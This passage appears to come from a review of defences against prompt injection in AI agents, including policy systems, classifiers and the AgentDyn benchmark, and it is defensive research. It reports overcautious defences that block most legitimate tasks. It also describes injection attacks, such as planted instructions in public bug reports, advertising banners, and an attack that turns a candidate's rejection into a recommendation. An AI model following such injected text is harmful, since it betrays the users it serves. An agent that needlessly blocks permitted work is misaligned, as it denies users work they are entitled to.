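The argument is convincing for a list that only the user can edit. It is weaker when the user asks the agent to fix a bug described in a public report, because strangers can often comment on such reports. The user probably meant the agent to take a description of the bug from the report, not instructions about which files to send where. Sapien relies on the user knowing who can write to the page, while Progent relies on an approver who can recognise a bad expansion. Conseca avoids both requirements by never changing the policy, but it may then block work the user wanted.

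Even a detailed policy allows some harmful actions. Tiffany and colleagues say there is generally no policy that permits only appropriate actions, because some requirements depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien can use a model judge to check a narrow question of this kind. The judge may be wrong or be manipulated by an injection, but its answer can't permit anything the other rules forbid. For example, a wrong answer can't allow the summary to go to a recipient those rules exclude.

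To test the policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and misleads every judge. They then checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for simple lists of permitted tools.

The researchers also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools, and wrote attacks that needed only the tools each task already used. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks, against 32.4% for the lists of tools. One attack changed a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that summary to do its job, so only a judgement about its contents could stop the change. The rates describe a worst case and can't be compared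 with attack success rates for agents that may resist an injection.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without a policy. On AgentDojo, they finished between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks. On part of Toolathlon, they finished 43 instead of 45 in 80 runs. Most of the failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy model had not seen. In one case, a rule required "London Luxury Hotel" but the database contained "London Luxury".

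Because these systems write rules during the task, nobody can verify the whole plan beforehand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents, found no study that guarantees in advance the safety of a plan the agent builds as it works. The survey suggests verifying templates for common types of plan, then checking that each new plan fits one. This could help with the weekly invoices, but a software repair may not resemble any earlier one.

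### AgentDyn: a benchmark of open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because most of AgentDojo's tasks let an agent plan everything in advance. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, managing GitHub repositories and daily life. Each task takes 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent can choose from about 33 tools. Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 560 test cases.

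In every task, the agent must follow a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop may ask for a one-time password that arrives by email, or GitHub may reject an upload and tell the agent either to download the latest version first or to overwrite it. Both are legitimate instructions, but overwriting could destroy a colleague's work. Li and colleagues put attacks only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a web page's advertising banner.

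The table shows the results for nine of the ten defences tested, with GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% | 70.0% | 0.4% |
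| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% | 68.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI | Text classifier | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | Text classifier | 10.0% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text classifier | 60.0% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter | Selects tools from the request at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
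| Progent | Checks calls against rules that can change | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then has a model judge departures | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that developers trained to resist injections. It completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. The original Llama model completed 10.0% of tasks, and 11.9% of attacks on it succeeded.

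The four defences that restrict the agent's actions stopped nearly all attacks but also prevented the agent from doing most of its work. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but that the agent needed later. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. Across twelve models, agents with Progent completed between 1.7% and 28.3% of the tasks.

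The learned classifiers did no better on open-ended tasks. ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from attacks, so they blocked both. Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful ones through but also missed many attacks. When it did detect one, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 60.0% to 20.8% when there was an attack.

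CaMeL's score of zero may partly reflect how Li and colleagues set it up. *AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on another benchmark, sorts AgentDyn's tasks by how much the request leaves open. The request leaves the choice of action open in 12 tasks, only the details of the action open in 30, and nothing open in the other 18. CaMeL failed even on those 18, though they may still include steps that the request doesn't mention, such as entering a one-time password. AutoDojo's developers did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks, so missing policies may also explain some of the failures.

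AgentDyn provides better evidence about how much work defences block than about how much security they add. Most of the results use one standard attack, which recent models usually resist. Adding Progent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the attack success rate by about 0.7 percentage points and the task completion rate by 55 points. Attacks that the researchers adapted to the scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 without a defence, so a policy would have more attacks to prevent if the attacker were stronger. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how much work an agent could finish if it could ask for help.

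### Later results on AgentDyn

Newer defences have reduced task completion much less. *Kairos* (2026) describes a defence that enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system. It reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDyn from 37.8% to 1.7%. The agent completed 51.7% of tasks when there was no attack, almost as many as without a defence. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

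In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores every tool call and result in database tables and checks where each value came from. If a user asks to buy the same shirt again, the product number must match a shirt in the user's order history. A product number from an advertisement for diet pills would fail this check, however persuasive the advertisement. They report that, with the open model Qwen3 235B, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 61% of tasks.

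How the system responds after blocking a call greatly affects how many tasks the agent completes. In a comparison of three versions, nearly all attacks failed with each. The share of tasks completed fell by 36.2% when the system ended the task at the first violation, and by 10.5% when it told the agent only that it had violated a policy. The share rose by 6.5% when the system explained which rule the agent had broken and where to find a permitted value. Better error messages might therefore have let agents complete some of the tasks they failed under earlier policies.

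However, after Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the policies, the researchers checked them by hand against the tasks and the benchmark's requirements. A company can't do this for a request that an employee made a minute ago. Rules about where data came from were also not enough, because in AgentDyn the information an agent needs is often in the same document as the attack. The system therefore had a model check text for instructions directed at the agent, so its zero attack success rate depends partly on a model's judgement.

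### Rules that a model writes and software tests

*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) examines the more limited question of whether a model can write a precise check when it has good examples. It covers 281 known vulnerabilities in routers, cameras and other connected devices. The system screens web requests sent to these devices, not content that an agent reads.

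For each vulnerability, a small language model received one attack request and identified the part that probably did the damage. It then wrote a test to separate the attack's value from harmless values in real traffic. Software ran the test against a simulated device, reported any failures to the model and let it try again, up to 13 times. If the test passed, a conventional program used the model's analysis to build a detection rule.

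The rules detected 81.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 281 harmless communications. But the researchers measured detection on the same requests they had used to create the rules, so 81.5% is the share of attacks for which the method produced a working rule. The test didn't measure how well the rules would catch variations of those attacks. With only 281 harmless examples, the actual false-alarm rate could still be around 1%.

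These rules are signatures of known attacks, like the rules in most intrusion-detection systems used in practice, so they aren't evidence that a model could describe everything legitimate in an open-ended task. The method also often failed on attacks that bypass a login or expose information, because the requests in those attacks can look ordinary.

The experiment's results are more encouraging for testing rules before using them. Without the repeated corrections, the detection rate fell from 81.5% to 41.3%. The false-positive rate stayed at zero, probably because each rule applied to only one address and one field.

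A company could draft a contract for its research agent in a similar way, then test it on records of past harmless tasks and have the model correct any rule that blocked legitimate work. On Alice's past emails, this would probably have caught the mistaken rule that every urgent reply needs "urgent" in its subject line. The company would also have to plant attacks in copies of the pages its agent reads, because harmless records can't show what the contract wrongly allows.
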